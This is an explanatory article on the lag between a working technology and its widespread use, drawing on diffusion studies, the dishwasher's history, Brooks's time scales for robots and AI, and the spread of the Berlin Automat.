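# The lag between a working technology and its widespread use: the Berlin Automat, the Roomba and forecasts of general-purpose machines

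## From a working demonstration to ordinary use

The lag between a working technology and its widespread use is the number of years between when a machine can do a job and when most people who could use it do. Marketing researchers study the lag to forecast sales, economists study it to explain differences between countries, and engineers and investors want to know when a new machine will start to matter. The lag is also relevant to forecasts about general-purpose robots, which are meant to do many different physical tasks, including ones they weren't specifically built for.

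Machines have come into ordinary use in very different ways. The Automat, a restaurant in which customers took food from coin-operated machines, opened in Berlin in 1895, spread quickly and later declined. The Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner that went on sale in 2002, became a mass product by doing much less than people expected of a household robot. The domestic dishwasher is closer to the usual picture of an invention that takes decades to come into wide use, though estimates of the delay vary with the source and the starting date.

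### Five dates

Anyone who says that a technology "took forty years" has chosen a start date and an end date from five possible dates, often without stating either.

An invention becomes *possible* when the science, components, materials and manufacturing methods it needs all exist. Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?*, an essay from a newsletter on the history of technology, adds a market to the list: somebody must be willing to pay what the thing costs. Nobody records the date when an invention becomes possible, so historians have to infer it, and their answer can shift a lot depending on which requirements they count. Navies took up flag signalling only in the late 1700s, long after coloured cloth was available, but a captain needs a telescope to read flags on a distant ship, so the lag begins when ships started carrying telescopes.

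A *demonstration* shows that a machine can do a task, usually in a setting its makers chose. *Time for a Change* (Grubler 1997) follows the economist Joseph Schumpeter in calling this the invention, and gives nuclear power as an example. Enrico Fermi's reactor in Chicago demonstrated controlled fission in 1942. Nuclear power's *launch*, the first sale of a finished product to ordinary buyers, came sixteen years later, when a plant at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, began to generate commercial electricity. By the late 1990s more than a hundred reactors supplied about a fifth of American electricity.

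*Takeoff* is the year in which slow early sales turn into rapid growth. In *Will It Ever Fly?* (1997), Golder and Tellis used a threshold rule to distinguish takeoff from a year of merely good sales. Only about 1.7 percent of possible buyers own the product at takeoff, according to *Take-off Disruption*, a chapter of lecture notes that summarises their work. People who hear that sales are growing rapidly may therefore wrongly assume that most homes already have the product.

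A technology is in *widespread use* when a stated large share of the people who could use it do so. Half is a convenient default and applies below unless another share is given. *Diffusion* is the whole process by which the technology spreads among those potential users.

### The dishwasher

Kohli, Lehmann and Pae (1999), in *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion*, dated the invention and launch of 32 household products that succeeded in the United States. They measured each product's *incubation time*, the years between a finished invention and the first substantial sales. The dishwasher had the longest, at 23 years. By their dates, Josephine Cochrane invented it in 1889, the first product reached the market in 1912, and sales peaked 49 years after that.

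Each of these figures is less certain than it looks. Hackaday's *Josephine Cochrane Invented the Modern Dishwasher in 1886* (2025) puts the invention three years earlier. In 1893 restaurants at the Chicago World's Fair used her machines to wash tens of thousands of dishes, which was a convincing public demonstration. Cochrane also had paying customers well before 1912, so that cannot be the year a dishwasher was first sold. Her main market, according to Smithsonian Magazine, was hotels and restaurants, which washed in volume and lost money on breakages. Kohli and colleagues were studying consumer goods, and they define launch as the year in which substantial sales data begin, partly because trade associations often do not track very low sales. 1912 therefore makes most sense as the start of the household market.

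The figure for the dishwasher's sales peak is even less reliable. Kohli and colleagues put the peak 49 years after the 1912 launch, but that is 1961, the last year of their sales data, which began in 1922. Sales may well have still been rising then, so the data show only that the peak came at least 49 years after launch. The growth curve they fitted to the same sales also suggests a later peak. With the curve's values for the dishwasher, their formula puts peak sales about 69 years after launch, in the early 1980s.

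Measuring ownership requires household surveys, because it can't be inferred from a peak in sales. *Households With Selected Appliances and Types of Main Heating Fuel*, from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), reports dishwashers in 35 percent of American households in 1978, 45 percent in 1993 and 50 percent in 1997. A different survey, by the Census Bureau, shows ownership approaching half sooner. Siebens (2013), in *Extended Measures of Well-Being*, reports 49.3 percent in 1992, with a margin of error of 0.7 points, and 56 percent in 1998. Ownership therefore reached half of US households sometime between 1992 and 1997, about a century after the machine was demonstrated to crowds in Chicago.

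| From | To | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Invention (1889) | Household launch (1912) | 23 |
| Household launch (1912) | Reported sales peak (1961) | 49 |
| Household launch (1912) | Half of US households (1992–1997) | 80–85 |
| Public demonstration (1893) | Half of US households (1992–1997) | 99–104 |
| Invention (1889) | Half of US households (1992–1997) | 103–108 |

Any of these rows could pass for "the lag". Takeoff is missing because Kohli and colleagues give no takeoff year for the dishwasher.

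The date when a technology counts as widely used also depends on who counts as a possible user. In 1992, dishwashers had passed the halfway mark among better-off Americans but were far from it among poor Americans. Short and Shea's *Beyond Poverty, Extended Measures of Well-Being* reports that 58.3 percent of people in families above the poverty line had one at home, compared with 19.6 percent of people in poor families.

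Ownership also overstates use. EIA's *Appliances in U.S. homes, by owner or renter status, 2024* (2026) counts 99.5 million homes with a dishwasher out of 132.5 million, or 75 percent, but 19.2 million of those households run it zero times a week. About 61 percent of all homes therefore use one weekly. The 2024 survey doesn't show how many machines stood idle in earlier decades, but if the share was similar, weekly use did not reach half of American homes until about 2003 at the earliest.

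### What "feasible" leaves out

*Technical feasibility* means that a machine can do a task under stated conditions, regardless of price. By that definition, a home dishwasher was feasible in 1900 in a kitchen with a good supply of hot water. But Washington Examiner's *A revolution left to soak* puts the price of Cochrane's machines at about $800 around the turn of the century, or $25,000 to $30,000 in today's money. BSH's *Meet the Inventor of the First Dishwasher*, a history page from an appliance maker, adds that most families could not afford the hot water, soap and sturdy plumbing the machine required. The machine was therefore practical for a hotel but not for a middle-class family.

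So calling a technology "feasible" conveys very little without further detail. For a robot that folds laundry, the claim should specify the task (one shirt laid flat, or a basket of mixed washing) and the setting (a laboratory bench, or a bedroom with a cat in it). It should also include how many garments in a hundred the robot folds successfully and how many months it runs before it needs a repair. Price has to be stated separately because it matters to buyers but is excluded from technical feasibility by definition.

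The Laundroid, a robotic wardrobe that folded clothes, went on sale in 2018. It had almost no sales, and its maker, Seven Dreamers, went bankrupt in 2019. *Case study*, from the US National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, attributes the failure to poor performance, large size and an unrealistic price. Folding clothes by machine was technically feasible, but the Laundroid was not practical. Roots of Progress makes a similar distinction for older inventions, noting that early threshing machines broke down too often, and early light bulbs burned out too fast, to be more than interesting prototypes.

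Of a demonstration's conditions, the amount of human help is the easiest for an audience to miss. *Remote operation*, the control or rescue of a machine by a person elsewhere, may leave no trace in a video. Even without a hidden operator, people may have to deal with whatever the machine leaves undone. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks (2026), a roboticist and co-founder of the company that made the Roomba, describes a ride across San Francisco in a driverless Waymo taxi. Waymo had promised in its app to take him to his house, but the car left him somewhere else after he had spent more than twenty minutes on the line with customer support. Driving across a city without a driver is remarkable, but it is a different task from taking a passenger home.

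### The S-shaped curve

Ownership of a new product usually follows an S-shaped curve. It grows slowly for a long time, then quickly, and then levels off as fewer new buyers remain.

The standard explanation, from Bass's *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969), is that when a person first buys a product depends on how many others already have. The marketing scholar Albers describes the model's buyers as innovators, who buy mainly for the product's benefits, and imitators, who buy mostly because of social pressure. Sales are slow at first because there are hardly any owners to imitate. They are highest in the middle, when there are many owners and many people who still lack the product, and they fall near the end because few people are left to buy.

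Dishwasher sales started unusually slowly. In the curve that Kohli and colleagues fitted to them, only about one potential buyer in 50,000 would have bought a dishwasher in a given year without the example of others, compared with an average of about one in 130 for all 32 products. Imitation is one possible reason for a slow start. Agarwal and Bayus give another in *The Market Evolution and Sales Takeoff of Product Innovations* (2002), where they argue that early sales are low because the first versions are primitive, and that sales take off once new firms enter and quality improves.

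Slow early adoption misleads forecasters. On a symmetrical S-curve, as Grubler notes, the rise from 1 percent to 50 percent takes about as long as the rise from 10 percent to 90 percent, and adoption stays low for much of that first period. Kohli and colleagues date the microwave oven's launch to 1955. According to the EIA's household table, 8 percent of American households had one in 1978 and 61 percent had one in 1987. A straight-line forecast based on the first two decades would have missed this increase. Over the same nine years, dishwasher ownership rose only from 35 to 43 percent.

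Whether the microwave spread quickly depends on where the measurement starts. Van den Bulte, in *New Product Diffusion Acceleration* (2000), defines the speed of diffusion as the time a product takes to go from one level of ownership to a higher one. By that measure the microwave was very fast. But it took some forty years to reach half of American homes after its invention, which Kohli and colleagues put in 1945.

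A technology's S-curve can level off far short of universal use. Grubler measures diffusion as the time a technology takes to go from 10 to 90 percent of its eventual maximum, which nobody knows for certain until growth has stopped. In the United States, 35 percent of households had a separate freezer in 1978, 32 percent in 2005 and, by the EIA's latest count, about 37 percent in 2024. Separate freezers seem to have stopped spreading decades ago, when well under half of households had one. Some products become less common after spreading. Waterbed heaters reached 15 percent of households in 1990 and had fallen to 2 percent by 2005.

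### Brooks's four time scales

The essay with the taxi ride covers a longer period than the five dates do, from the first research to changes in the whole economy. Brooks, who also publishes dated predictions about robots and AI, divides technological change into four time scales and thinks many bad forecasts come from jumping between them.

Brooks estimates that research takes ten to twenty years to get from a new idea to a solid laboratory demonstration, and much longer where there are false starts or one very hard step. His main example is the neural network, the kind of program behind today's AI. Researchers published the first computational model of a neuron in 1943, and the dominant version dates from 1960. Large networks took over image labelling in 2012, and large language models, which produce text, followed about a decade later. Brooks calls this sixty years of research, which is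 right counting from 1960, though the figure is nearer eighty counting from 1943. In *Deployment at scale takes decades*, he also cites a contribution of his own to robotics that took thirty years to start becoming practical.

Hype has its own time scale, which Brooks does not quantify but which can evidently be short. He recalls that in mid-2025 no bus in San Francisco carried an advertisement for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user. By August 2026 he found it hard to spot an AI advertisement on a bus that was not about agents. Research can add to the excitement, because once a technique works in the laboratory, new variations on it may appear every six months or so.

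Deployment at scale is the step from a solidly engineered product to mass adoption. Brooks writes that this typically takes 20 years or more for software, even though another copy costs nothing to make, because some businesses wait to see how others get on and some do not want to change how they work. Bell Labs began developing the operating system Unix in 1969, and commercial versions shipped about 15 years later. Work on Linux, a free version, started in 1991, but Microsoft did not adopt it until 2012. Hardware takes even longer. Brooks first heard a talk about a car driving itself on a freeway near Munich in 1987. In 2026 Waymo had licences for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, a tiny number compared with all the cars in the city.

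Reshaping the economy is the slowest of the four. Brooks estimates that it takes more than fifty years of continuous, large-scale deployment, and cites home electrification, commercial air travel and container shipping as examples.

Brooks, a roboticist, based these durations on his own judgement rather than measurement. He chose the cases himself rather than sampling them, and he does not say what share of users counts as mass adoption. The cases also do not always fit his definitions. He defines deployment as starting from a finished product, but for the self-driving car he counts from a demonstration about three decades before anyone could pay for a ride. His scheme has no separate time scale for the years engineers spend turning a demonstration into a product, which make up most of the wait for the self-driving car.

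One reader asked in the comments whether these cycles are getting shorter, perhaps ten years now where the car needed fifty. Brooks replied that this was the "this time is different" mistake, and that people like to believe they live at a special moment. People may well like to believe that, but the cycles could still have shortened. To find out, someone would have to date a large number of technologies by the same rules.

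## How long the lag has been

Economists and marketing researchers have published several studies that each date many technologies, and the average lags they report run from six years to 45. Much of that spread comes from measuring different periods. Some researchers start at a patent, others at a laboratory prototype or the first sale. They end at takeoff, at peak sales, at a fifth of peak use, or in the year a technology first reached a country. None of them measures the period that forecasts about machines usually cover, from a working demonstration to use by half of the people who could use it, so that figure has to be pieced together.

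Brian Potter's 2026 study of 166 inventions measures an earlier gap, from when an invention became possible to when somebody made it. The lags below all start once the invention exists.

### From patent to peak sales

Household goods have some of the best records. Kohli and colleagues dated 32 products: ten major appliances (including the dishwasher), eleven smaller housewares and eleven consumer electronics products. Incubation, the time from finished invention to substantial sales, averaged 8.3 years, with a median of seven. Fourteen of the products reached substantial sales in five years or less, and the electric knife did so within the year.

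The average is low because Kohli and colleagues count from the last patent before launch, and inventors often file several. The zipper, which they mention but did not include in the sample, shows how much this can matter. It was first patented in 1893, the modern version was patented in 1913, and sales did not take off until the 1930s. Counting from 1913 instead of 1893 shortens the lag by twenty years.

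After launch, sales took another 19.6 years on average to peak. That figure covers only 28 of the products, because sales of video recorders, CD players, personal computers and cellular phones had not peaked when the data ended in 1992. The 28 products took about 27 years from finished invention to peak sales. This is slightly less than the sum of 8.3 and 19.6 years, because the 8.3-year average incubation time includes the other four products, which had unusually long incubation times.

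Products that were slow to reach the market also tended to grow slowly afterwards. The correlation between incubation time and time to peak was 0.68, where 1 is a perfect match. Kohli and colleagues had expected this, since a product that is complicated or requires new habits stays that way after launch. They also found that incubation time improved forecasts. When they predicted a product's spread from its first few years of sales, the average error was 34.3 percent. Adding the type of product and its launch year lowered the error only to 33.1 percent, but also adding incubation time lowered it to 26.1 percent.

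### The Bass model and the microwave oven

Peak sales is a handy marker because, in the Bass model of innovators and imitators, it comes close to the halfway point of diffusion. The model assumes a fixed group of people who will eventually buy. F(t) is the share of that group who have bought by year t, and f(t) is the rate at which they are buying at that moment. The adoption equation is:

f(t) / (1 − F(t)) = p + q × F(t)

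The left-hand side is the chance that someone who has not yet bought the product buys it in a given year. The coefficient of innovation, p, is the part of that chance that does not depend on other buyers. The coefficient of imitation, q, is multiplied by the share of potential buyers who already own the product, so imitation adds nothing at launch and more each year after that. Kohli and colleagues found average values of 0.0076 for p and 0.2759 for q. With those values, the chance is less than 1 percent in the first year and about one in seven per year once half of the potential buyers own the product.

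Multiplying both sides by 1 − F(t) gives the sales rate, (p + qF)(1 − F). The first bracket grows as owners accumulate, and the second shrinks as the supply of non-owners runs out. Sales are highest when F equals ½ − p/(2q). Since p is usually tiny compared with q, that is just short of half of all eventual buyers. The time from launch to that peak is:

t* = ln(q/p) / (p + q)

For the microwave oven, Kohli and colleagues estimated the Bass model's p at 0.0002 and q at 0.1754. Dividing q by p gives 877, whose natural logarithm is 6.78, and dividing that by the sum of p and q, 0.1756, gives a predicted peak about 39 years after launch. Sales actually peaked 32 years after the 1955 launch. The sales data began only in 1970, so the curve for the first fifteen years is an extrapolation. Kohli and colleagues describe the model as excellent at fitting past sales but unreliable for forecasting early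 in a product's life. Here it missed the peak by seven years even with two decades of sales data.

The formula does show why the wait for peak sales can be so long. In the microwave's first year, only about one potential buyer in 5,000 would have bought without seeing anyone else do it. If p had been ten times higher, the predicted peak would have come after 25 years. Doubling q instead would have brought it down to 21. The electric knife is at the other extreme, with p larger than q. The formula gives it a negative time to peak, meaning that sales should fall from the day of launch, but they peaked after two years.

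Half of eventual buyers can be far fewer than half of households. Separate freezers levelled off at a little over a third of American homes, so they reached the halfway point when fewer than one home in five had one. The rule that sales peak at the halfway point is also only approximate. Kohli and colleagues put the peak in microwave sales in 1987, when the EIA's household survey found microwaves in 61 percent of homes, which was somewhat past the halfway point.

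### From first sale to takeoff

Takeoff comes much sooner. Golder and Tellis found an average of six years between introduction and takeoff in the 16 product categories that reached the American market after the Second World War. Their full sample was 31 categories, according to the lecture notes in *Take-off Disruption*. At takeoff, sales rose by more than 400 percent on average, and the post-war products cost 63 percent of their launch price. Many products took off when their price neared $1,000, $500 or $100.

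A product is still far from widespread use at takeoff, when typically 1.7 percent of buyers have adopted it. With Kohli and colleagues' average values for p and q, the Bass model takes another eleven years to reach half of buyers. A fairly typical household product would therefore reach that point about 17 years after launch, not counting the years between invention and launch.

The researchers disagree about what causes takeoff. Golder and Tellis found that price and the share of homes that already owned the product were strongly associated with its timing. Agarwal and Bayus studied 30 consumer and industrial innovations sold in the United States over 150 years and found that new firms entering the market explained the timing better than price cuts did. They argue that demand grows as competing firms improve the product, even if the price does not fall.

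Neither result establishes what causes takeoff. A manufacturer may cut prices because it expects to sell in volume, and Golder and Tellis acknowledge that their explanatory variables have this kind of problem. Firms also have good reason to enter a market they think is about to grow. The number of competitors is still worth watching when forecasting, because a product with only one maker may be further from takeoff than its falling price suggests.

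### From the laboratory to a fifth of peak use

*How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?* (Gross, Hanna and colleagues, 2018) is the best attempt to time the whole process. It measures the time from the first laboratory test of a prototype until use reached 20 percent of its peak, or 20 percent of the latest count for technologies that were still spreading. Its 13 cases include consumer products and four ways of generating electricity, and it mostly tracks them in countries that adopted them early.

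The median lag was 32 years. Flat-screen LCD televisions were fastest at 20 years, and cars were slowest at 69. The median includes LED lights at 24 years, although they had not reached the end point in 2016, when they made up only 0.6 percent of the bulbs in British homes. The median is still 32 years as long as LED lights reached that point by 2024.

The time before the first sale and the time after it each had a median of 18 years, but the length of one does little to predict the length of the other. Video recorders took 19 years to get from the laboratory to the shops, then only eight to reach a fifth of their peak. Compact fluorescent bulbs were on sale within five years but took another 27 to reach the same level. The correlation between the two periods is only about 0.1, leaving out LED lights, which had not finished spreading, and gas turbines, which European rules held back for 15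 years. That is much weaker than the link Kohli and colleagues found between incubation and later growth. The two teams divide the wait at somewhat different points, and a dozen cases are too few to tell which result is more typical.

The median lag was 27 years for new products that replaced something familiar, 35.5 for products that had to create a market, and 43 for electricity generation. Gross and colleagues suggest that a replacement can use existing infrastructure and institutions, whereas an entirely new product may have to wait for them to develop. They also warn against drawing strong conclusions from such small groups. Two of the four products that had to create a market, cash machines and video recorders, took less than three decades.

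The 69-year lag for the car surprised even Gross and colleagues, but it reflects their end point more than how long Americans waited for cars. Their end point was the year the car reached 20 percent of its peak. They counted 258 million household vehicles in the United States in 2014, which put the end point in 1954, when there were 53 million. The number of cars kept growing because the population grew and people became richer. The lag would be shorter if it were measured against the number of families who could have used a car in 1930 or 1950.

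### From invention to arrival in a country

The figure of around 45 years comes from research on why some countries are richer than others. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated that 15 technologies reached 166 countries an average of 45 years after invention. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) estimated a lag of 42 years from 25 technologies in 139 countries. The most recent study, *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026), is a working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) that estimated a lag of 41 years from 31 technologies in 139 countries. The three results are not independent, because they draw on the same historical database and closely related methods, and Fink and colleagues built directly on Comin and Mestieri's sample.

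No register lists the year the telegraph or the tractor arrived in each country, so the economists infer it from how use grew. Their equation includes the logarithm of the number of years since arrival, which rises steeply at first and then flattens. This term adds ten times as much yearly growth five years after arrival as it does fifty years after. If two countries are otherwise alike, the technology probably arrived later in the one where use is still climbing steeply.

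The 2008 version of Comin and Hobijn's paper found an average lag of 47 years overall and uses steam and motor ships as its example. The first American patent for a steamboat dates from 1788. Comin and Hobijn estimate from the curves that the ships arrived in the United States in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959. These dates are rough. The model fits Japan's shipping badly, for instance, because the Second World War destroyed most of the country's merchant fleet. Comin and Hobijn also discarded about a third of their 1,278 estimates, mostly because those estimates put a technology's arrival more than ten years before its invention.

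More importantly for forecasting, a technology can reach a country without being widely used there. Comin and Mestieri measure when a technology arrived in a country separately from how heavily the country uses it. Non-Western countries used the technologies they had adopted about half as intensively as Western countries did, and the gap was wider for recent inventions than for those of 200 years ago.

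| Study | Sample | Start | End | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli and colleagues | 32 successful household products, US | Last patent before launch | First substantial sales | Mean 8.3 years |
| Kohli and colleagues | The 28 of these whose sales had peaked | First substantial sales | Peak sales | Mean 19.6 years |
| Golder and Tellis | 16 post-war categories of household product, US | Introduction | Takeoff | Mean 6 years |
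| Agarwal and Bayus | 30 consumer and industrial innovations, US | First commercial sale | Takeoff | Entry of firms explains timing better than price |
| Gross and colleagues | 13 successful innovations, mostly in early markets | First laboratory prototype | 20% of peak use | 20 to 69 years, median 32 |
| Comin and Hobijn | 15 technologies, 166 countries | Invention | Estimated arrival in a country | Mean 45 years |
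| Comin and Mestieri | 25 technologies, 139 countries | Invention | Estimated arrival in a country | Mean 42 years |
| Fink and colleagues | 31 technologies, 139 countries | Invention, or launch for mobile networks | Estimated arrival in a country | Mean 41 years |

### Why the world average is wrong for rich countries

The 45-year average is far too long for rich countries, though people there sometimes quote it as the time an invention takes to catch on where they live. Only 22 percent of the country-technology pairs in Comin and Mestieri's data come from Western countries, a group in which they include Japan, while about two thirds come from the poorest third of the world's countries. The average therefore largely measures how long inventions took to reach poor countries.

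Comin and Hobijn's 2008 version lists the American figures. Steam and motor ships took 25 years to arrive in the United States, compared with a world average of 118. The lag was 15 years for cars and two for telephones, compared with world averages of 46 and 54. Across all 15 technologies, the American average is about 21 years, compared with 46 for the world, so using the world average for the United States would more than double the estimated lag.

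But the shorter figure still covers only the time until a technology arrives, not until it becomes widespread. For the car, Comin and Hobijn count from 1885, as do Gross and colleagues. Comin and Hobijn estimate that it arrived in the United States in 1900, after 15 years. By Gross and colleagues' rule, it took 69 years to become widespread there. Both figures are valid, so someone could cite either one, depending on whether they wanted the car's adoption to look fast or slow.

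Lags depend even more on the technology than on the country. In Fink and colleagues' data, the technology alone accounts for 58 percent of the variation in lags, and the country alone accounts for 28 percent. Within the United States, Comin and Hobijn's estimates run from two years for the telephone to 57 for passenger railways, so an average across such different technologies is a weak guide to the lag for the next one.

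### Whether lags are shrinking

The evidence for shrinking lags appears strong. Comin and Hobijn found that a technology invented ten years later than another reached countries, on average, 4.3 years sooner after its invention, and that the trend was similar before and after 1950. Golder and Tellis found that household products introduced before the Second World War needed 18 years to take off, three times as long as those introduced after it. *Global Takeoff of New Products* (2008), which followed 16 products across 31 countries, also found that takeoff became faster over time.

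In their summary, Fink and colleagues report the sharpest fall in adoption lags, from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. Their table of results does not support the second number. It includes only two technologies from after 2000, the third and fourth generations of mobile network (3G and 4G), with average lags of seven and two years, or about five years when weighted by the number of countries. The same calculation gives 55 years for technologies from before 1950 and 16.5 for those from 1950 onwards, so the 15 years in the summary may describe the period since 1950.

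The larger problem is that the lags are measured from different stages of development. Fink and colleagues date 2G, 3G and 4G from their commercial launches, in Finland in 1991, Japan in 2001 and Norway in 2009, so those lags exclude all the earlier research, engineering and testing. They date electric cars from a prototype that General Motors displayed in 1973, and solar power from a cell made at Bell Labs in 1954. This gives electric cars an average lag of 37 years and solar power one of 56. Both estimated arrivals fall around 2010, about when 4G networks were starting up.

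Experts can choose very different starting dates for the same technology. Fink and colleagues date wind power from a large Danish turbine of 1978, while Gross and colleagues start in 1957. Using the earlier date would nearly double the average lag for wind, from 23 years to 44.

The end point of the lag is also different for mobile networks. Fink and colleagues count the people who live within range of a signal, whether or not they own a phone that can use it, while for electric cars they count the cars themselves. A mobile operator can cover a city by upgrading its masts, but each electric car needs a buyer. 4G was also the fourth version of a service that already had customers, so its two-year lag is closer to the time a new model takes to replace an old one than to the time a new kind of machine takes to spread.

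These choices matter most for Fink and colleagues' claim that diffusion has sped up sharply since 1990. They estimate that the lag has fallen by 5.7 percent with each later year of invention since then, compared with 0.9 percent before. But the only technologies after 1990 in their data are 2G, 3G and 4G. They kept only 98 of the 251 country estimates for these networks and rejected the rest as implausible or too imprecise. Only 12 of the estimates behind the post-1990 trend come from advanced economies, and Fink and colleagues urge caution about that group.

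A more general reason to distrust a downward trend is that recent inventions have not existed long enough to show a long lag. Comin and Hobijn's data stopped in 2003, so the longest possible lag for the internet, which they date from 1983, was 20 years. Steamships could reach a country nearly two centuries after their invention and still be counted. Countries that a new technology has not reached have no arrival date to include.

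Recent inventions can seem to spread faster than they do when a sample leaves out the slow ones. All seven inventions from 1950 or later in Comin and Mestieri's sample had average lags of 19 years or less. Fink and colleagues added solar power, electric cars and wind power, which date from between 1954 and 1978 and have average lags of 56, 37 and 23 years. Some inventions from the 1990s and 2000s will probably look just as slow once they have spread.

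The best evidence of a real decline comes from rich countries, where the records are most complete. Fink and colleagues have data on an average of 29.5 of the 31 technologies for each advanced economy, compared with 12.4 for each African country. In advanced economies, lags fall by about 0.7 percent for each later year of invention. The fitted line gives a typical lag of 39 years for something invented in 1820 and 20 years for something invented in 1920. Halving the lag over a century is a substantial improvement, but much less than the drop from fifty years to ten that Brooks's reader had in mind. Elsewhere the fall was steeper, at 1.2 percent a year, mainly because poorer countries started so far behind.

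For household products, whether the lag has shortened depends on which part of it is measured. Kohli and colleagues found essentially no correlation (0.02) between a product's launch year and its incubation time, the wait from invention to launch. Products launched in the 1970s and 1980s had waited about as long as those launched in the 1910s and 1920s. The time from launch to peak sales was shorter for later products, with a correlation of −0.61. Some of that fall is an artifact of the sample, because later products were included only if their sales peaked quickly. A product launched in 1975 had to peak within 17 years, which excluded the video recorder and the personal computer, both launched that year.

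Gross and colleagues also found that newer technologies appear to spread faster, but they give a similar warning. If its use is still growing, a technology may seem to have passed 20 percent of its peak when it has reached only 10 percent of its eventual maximum.

Inventions seem to cross borders faster than they used to, and new household products seem to take off sooner after they go on sale. There is much less reason to think that the time between a finished invention and its first real market has shortened. The short lags of products already on sale are therefore a poor guide for a forecaster who has seen only a prototype. The average lag also cannot keep shrinking by 4.3 years per decade, because it was eight years for the internet and at that rate would reach zero for something invented in about 2002.

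### The missing failures

Nearly all these figures describe technologies that succeeded. Kohli and colleagues restricted their sample to successful products, partly because data on failures are hard to find. Gross and colleagues deliberately chose technologies that had become widely used. Comin and Mestieri selected 25 of the 104 technologies in their database because they had records from both rich and poor countries, including the early years of diffusion. They assumed that those 25 represented all technologies invented in the period, which is a strong assumption because the list includes electricity, railways and the telephone.

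Studying only successful products can make a forecast too optimistic. Suppose that ten new machines go on sale in the same year. Five take off after six years, and the other five still have hardly any buyers after thirty. A study of the successes would correctly report an average of six years to takeoff for those five. But on launch day, any given one of the ten should have been expected to have only an even chance of taking off within thirty years. Someone who predicts that a new product will "probably take off in about six years" is assuming that it will take off at all.

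The Laundroid folding machine would not appear in any of these averages, because its maker went bankrupt before the machine found a market. It has no takeoff, sales peak or year of widespread use to measure. Leaving such products out makes the typical lag look shorter and success look more likely. It also makes the causes of delay harder to identify, because a feature shared by all the successes may have been just as common among the failures.

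To correct for this, a researcher would have to list products at launch or earlier, before anyone knew how they would do, and follow all of them. If a product had not taken off by the end of the study, its lag would be recorded as at least the time elapsed so far. All three takeoff studies used a statistical method suited to this kind of data, the hazard model, which estimates the chance that an event happens in each year given that it has not happened yet. The method can account for a product that has not taken off, but only if that product was on the list.

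Technologies in these samples can count as successes even if they later became obsolete. Gross and colleagues include the video recorder and the cathode-ray television, both of which spread to enormous numbers of homes before they became obsolete. They measure the lag only until adoption rises to a fifth of its peak, so a technology that people later abandoned counts the same as one they kept.

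## The Berlin Automat: fast spread, partial automation and decline

People took up the Automat quickly and later abandoned it. It spread to several German cities within two years of its first appearance in Berlin. Its largest operator, the American company Horn & Hardart, served more than 800,000 people a day in the mid-1950s and closed its last Automat in 1991. The machines did much less of a restaurant's work than the name implies, which helps to explain both the quick spread and the decline.

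### Two openings in Berlin

Two Berlin venues have a claim to be the first Automat. In June 1895 a coin-operated buffet began selling drinks and sandwiches in the grounds of the Berlin zoo. According to *Before Horn & Hardart* (2010), a post on the historian Jan Whitaker's blog Restaurant-ing through history, customers bought 22,000 cups of coffee, 5,400 sandwiches and 9,000 glasses of wine or cordial on its first Sunday. Over a twelve-hour day that would be about 50 items a minute, which would have required many machines and a steady crowd. Whitaker doesn't give a source for these figures, which could come from the operator's own publicity.

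The second opening was at the Berlin trade exposition, which began in Treptower Park on 1 May 1896 (Geppert 2007, *Weltstadt für einen Sommer*). There the engineer Max Sielaff presented an "automatisches Restaurant" that served hot meals as well as sandwiches and drinks. Sielaff had developed the first vending machine for chocolate bars in the 1880s, according to Collectors Weekly's *Coin-Op Cuisine*.

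The 1895 opening was a buffet in a park, and the 1896 opening was a restaurant with cooked food. The etymologist Barry Popik, who collected early press reports in *Automat (or, Automated Restaurant)*, is among the writers who date the first automatic restaurant to 1896. According to one of those reports, from *Scientific American* in July 1903, European cities had had automatic restaurants "for the last nine years". That would put the first in 1894, before either opening, but the figure is probably a loose count.

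It is harder to establish who built what. Several modern accounts credit the zoo buffet to a company called Quisisana. Restaurant-ing through history describes Quisisana as apparently a competitor of Sielaff's, and mentions an automatic restaurant of that name in St Petersburg around 1900. Accounts also disagree about the first American Automat, which Joseph Horn and Frank Hardart opened in Philadelphia. *Horn & Hardart Automat-Cafeteria Building* (2007), a report by New York City's Landmarks Preservation Commission, says they ordered the machinery from Quisisana, while other accounts say it came from Sielaff's factory. Sielaff's part in the 1896 restaurant is fairly certain, but Quisisana's part in the 1895 buffet is less certain because the evidence comes from accounts written long afterwards.

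### A fast start

Other cities copied the Automat almost at once. By March 1897 German cities had several automatic restaurants, according to another press report in Popik's collection, and one won a gold medal at the Brussels world's fair that year. Paris had similar buffets along its boulevards by 1900, and London had an automatic restaurant by January 1902. *A German Institution*, an article from *Chambers's Journal* that a New Zealand newspaper reprinted in 1912, describes Automats all over Berlin and in cities as far apart as Cologne and Königsberg.

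The Automat spread quickly partly because engineers had little left to invent. In 1883 the British inventor Percival Everitt patented a machine that sold postcards and notepaper, and five years later Thomas Adams developed machines to sell chewing gum on New York railway platforms. Sielaff's restaurant combined devices of this kind in one room. The Automat also did not depend on households buying equipment, as the dishwasher did, which required a home with money, plumbing and hot water. It needed one investor and a busy street, and customers had to buy only their lunch.

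As with the dishwasher, the length of the lag depends on the starting date. It is less than two years if counted from the zoo buffet to the other German restaurants, and about fourteen if counted from Everitt's patent. Whitaker also mentions a slot machine that may have dispensed holy water in Egypt more than 2,000 years ago, and counting from that machine would make the lag many centuries long.

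The American start was less smooth. Newspapers announced automatic restaurants for Philadelphia and St Louis in 1897, but Whitaker found no sign that either opened. Hardart visited an Automat in Berlin in 1900, and the equipment took two years to reach Philadelphia because the first order was lost in a shipwreck. The Philadelphia Automat opened at 818 Chestnut Street, and the Philadelphia Inquirer's *The Automat Is Born* gives the date as 12 June 1902.

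New York's first Automat opened that December under a different owner, James Harcombe, who reportedly spent more than $75,000 on it. The restaurant, near Union Square, had inlaid mirrors and served lobster Newburg and cocktails on tap. One newspaper predicted that a dozen more would quickly follow. Restaurant-ing through history's *The automat, an east coast oasis* (2009) reports that Harcombe's ran into financial trouble soon after opening and had disappeared by about 1910.

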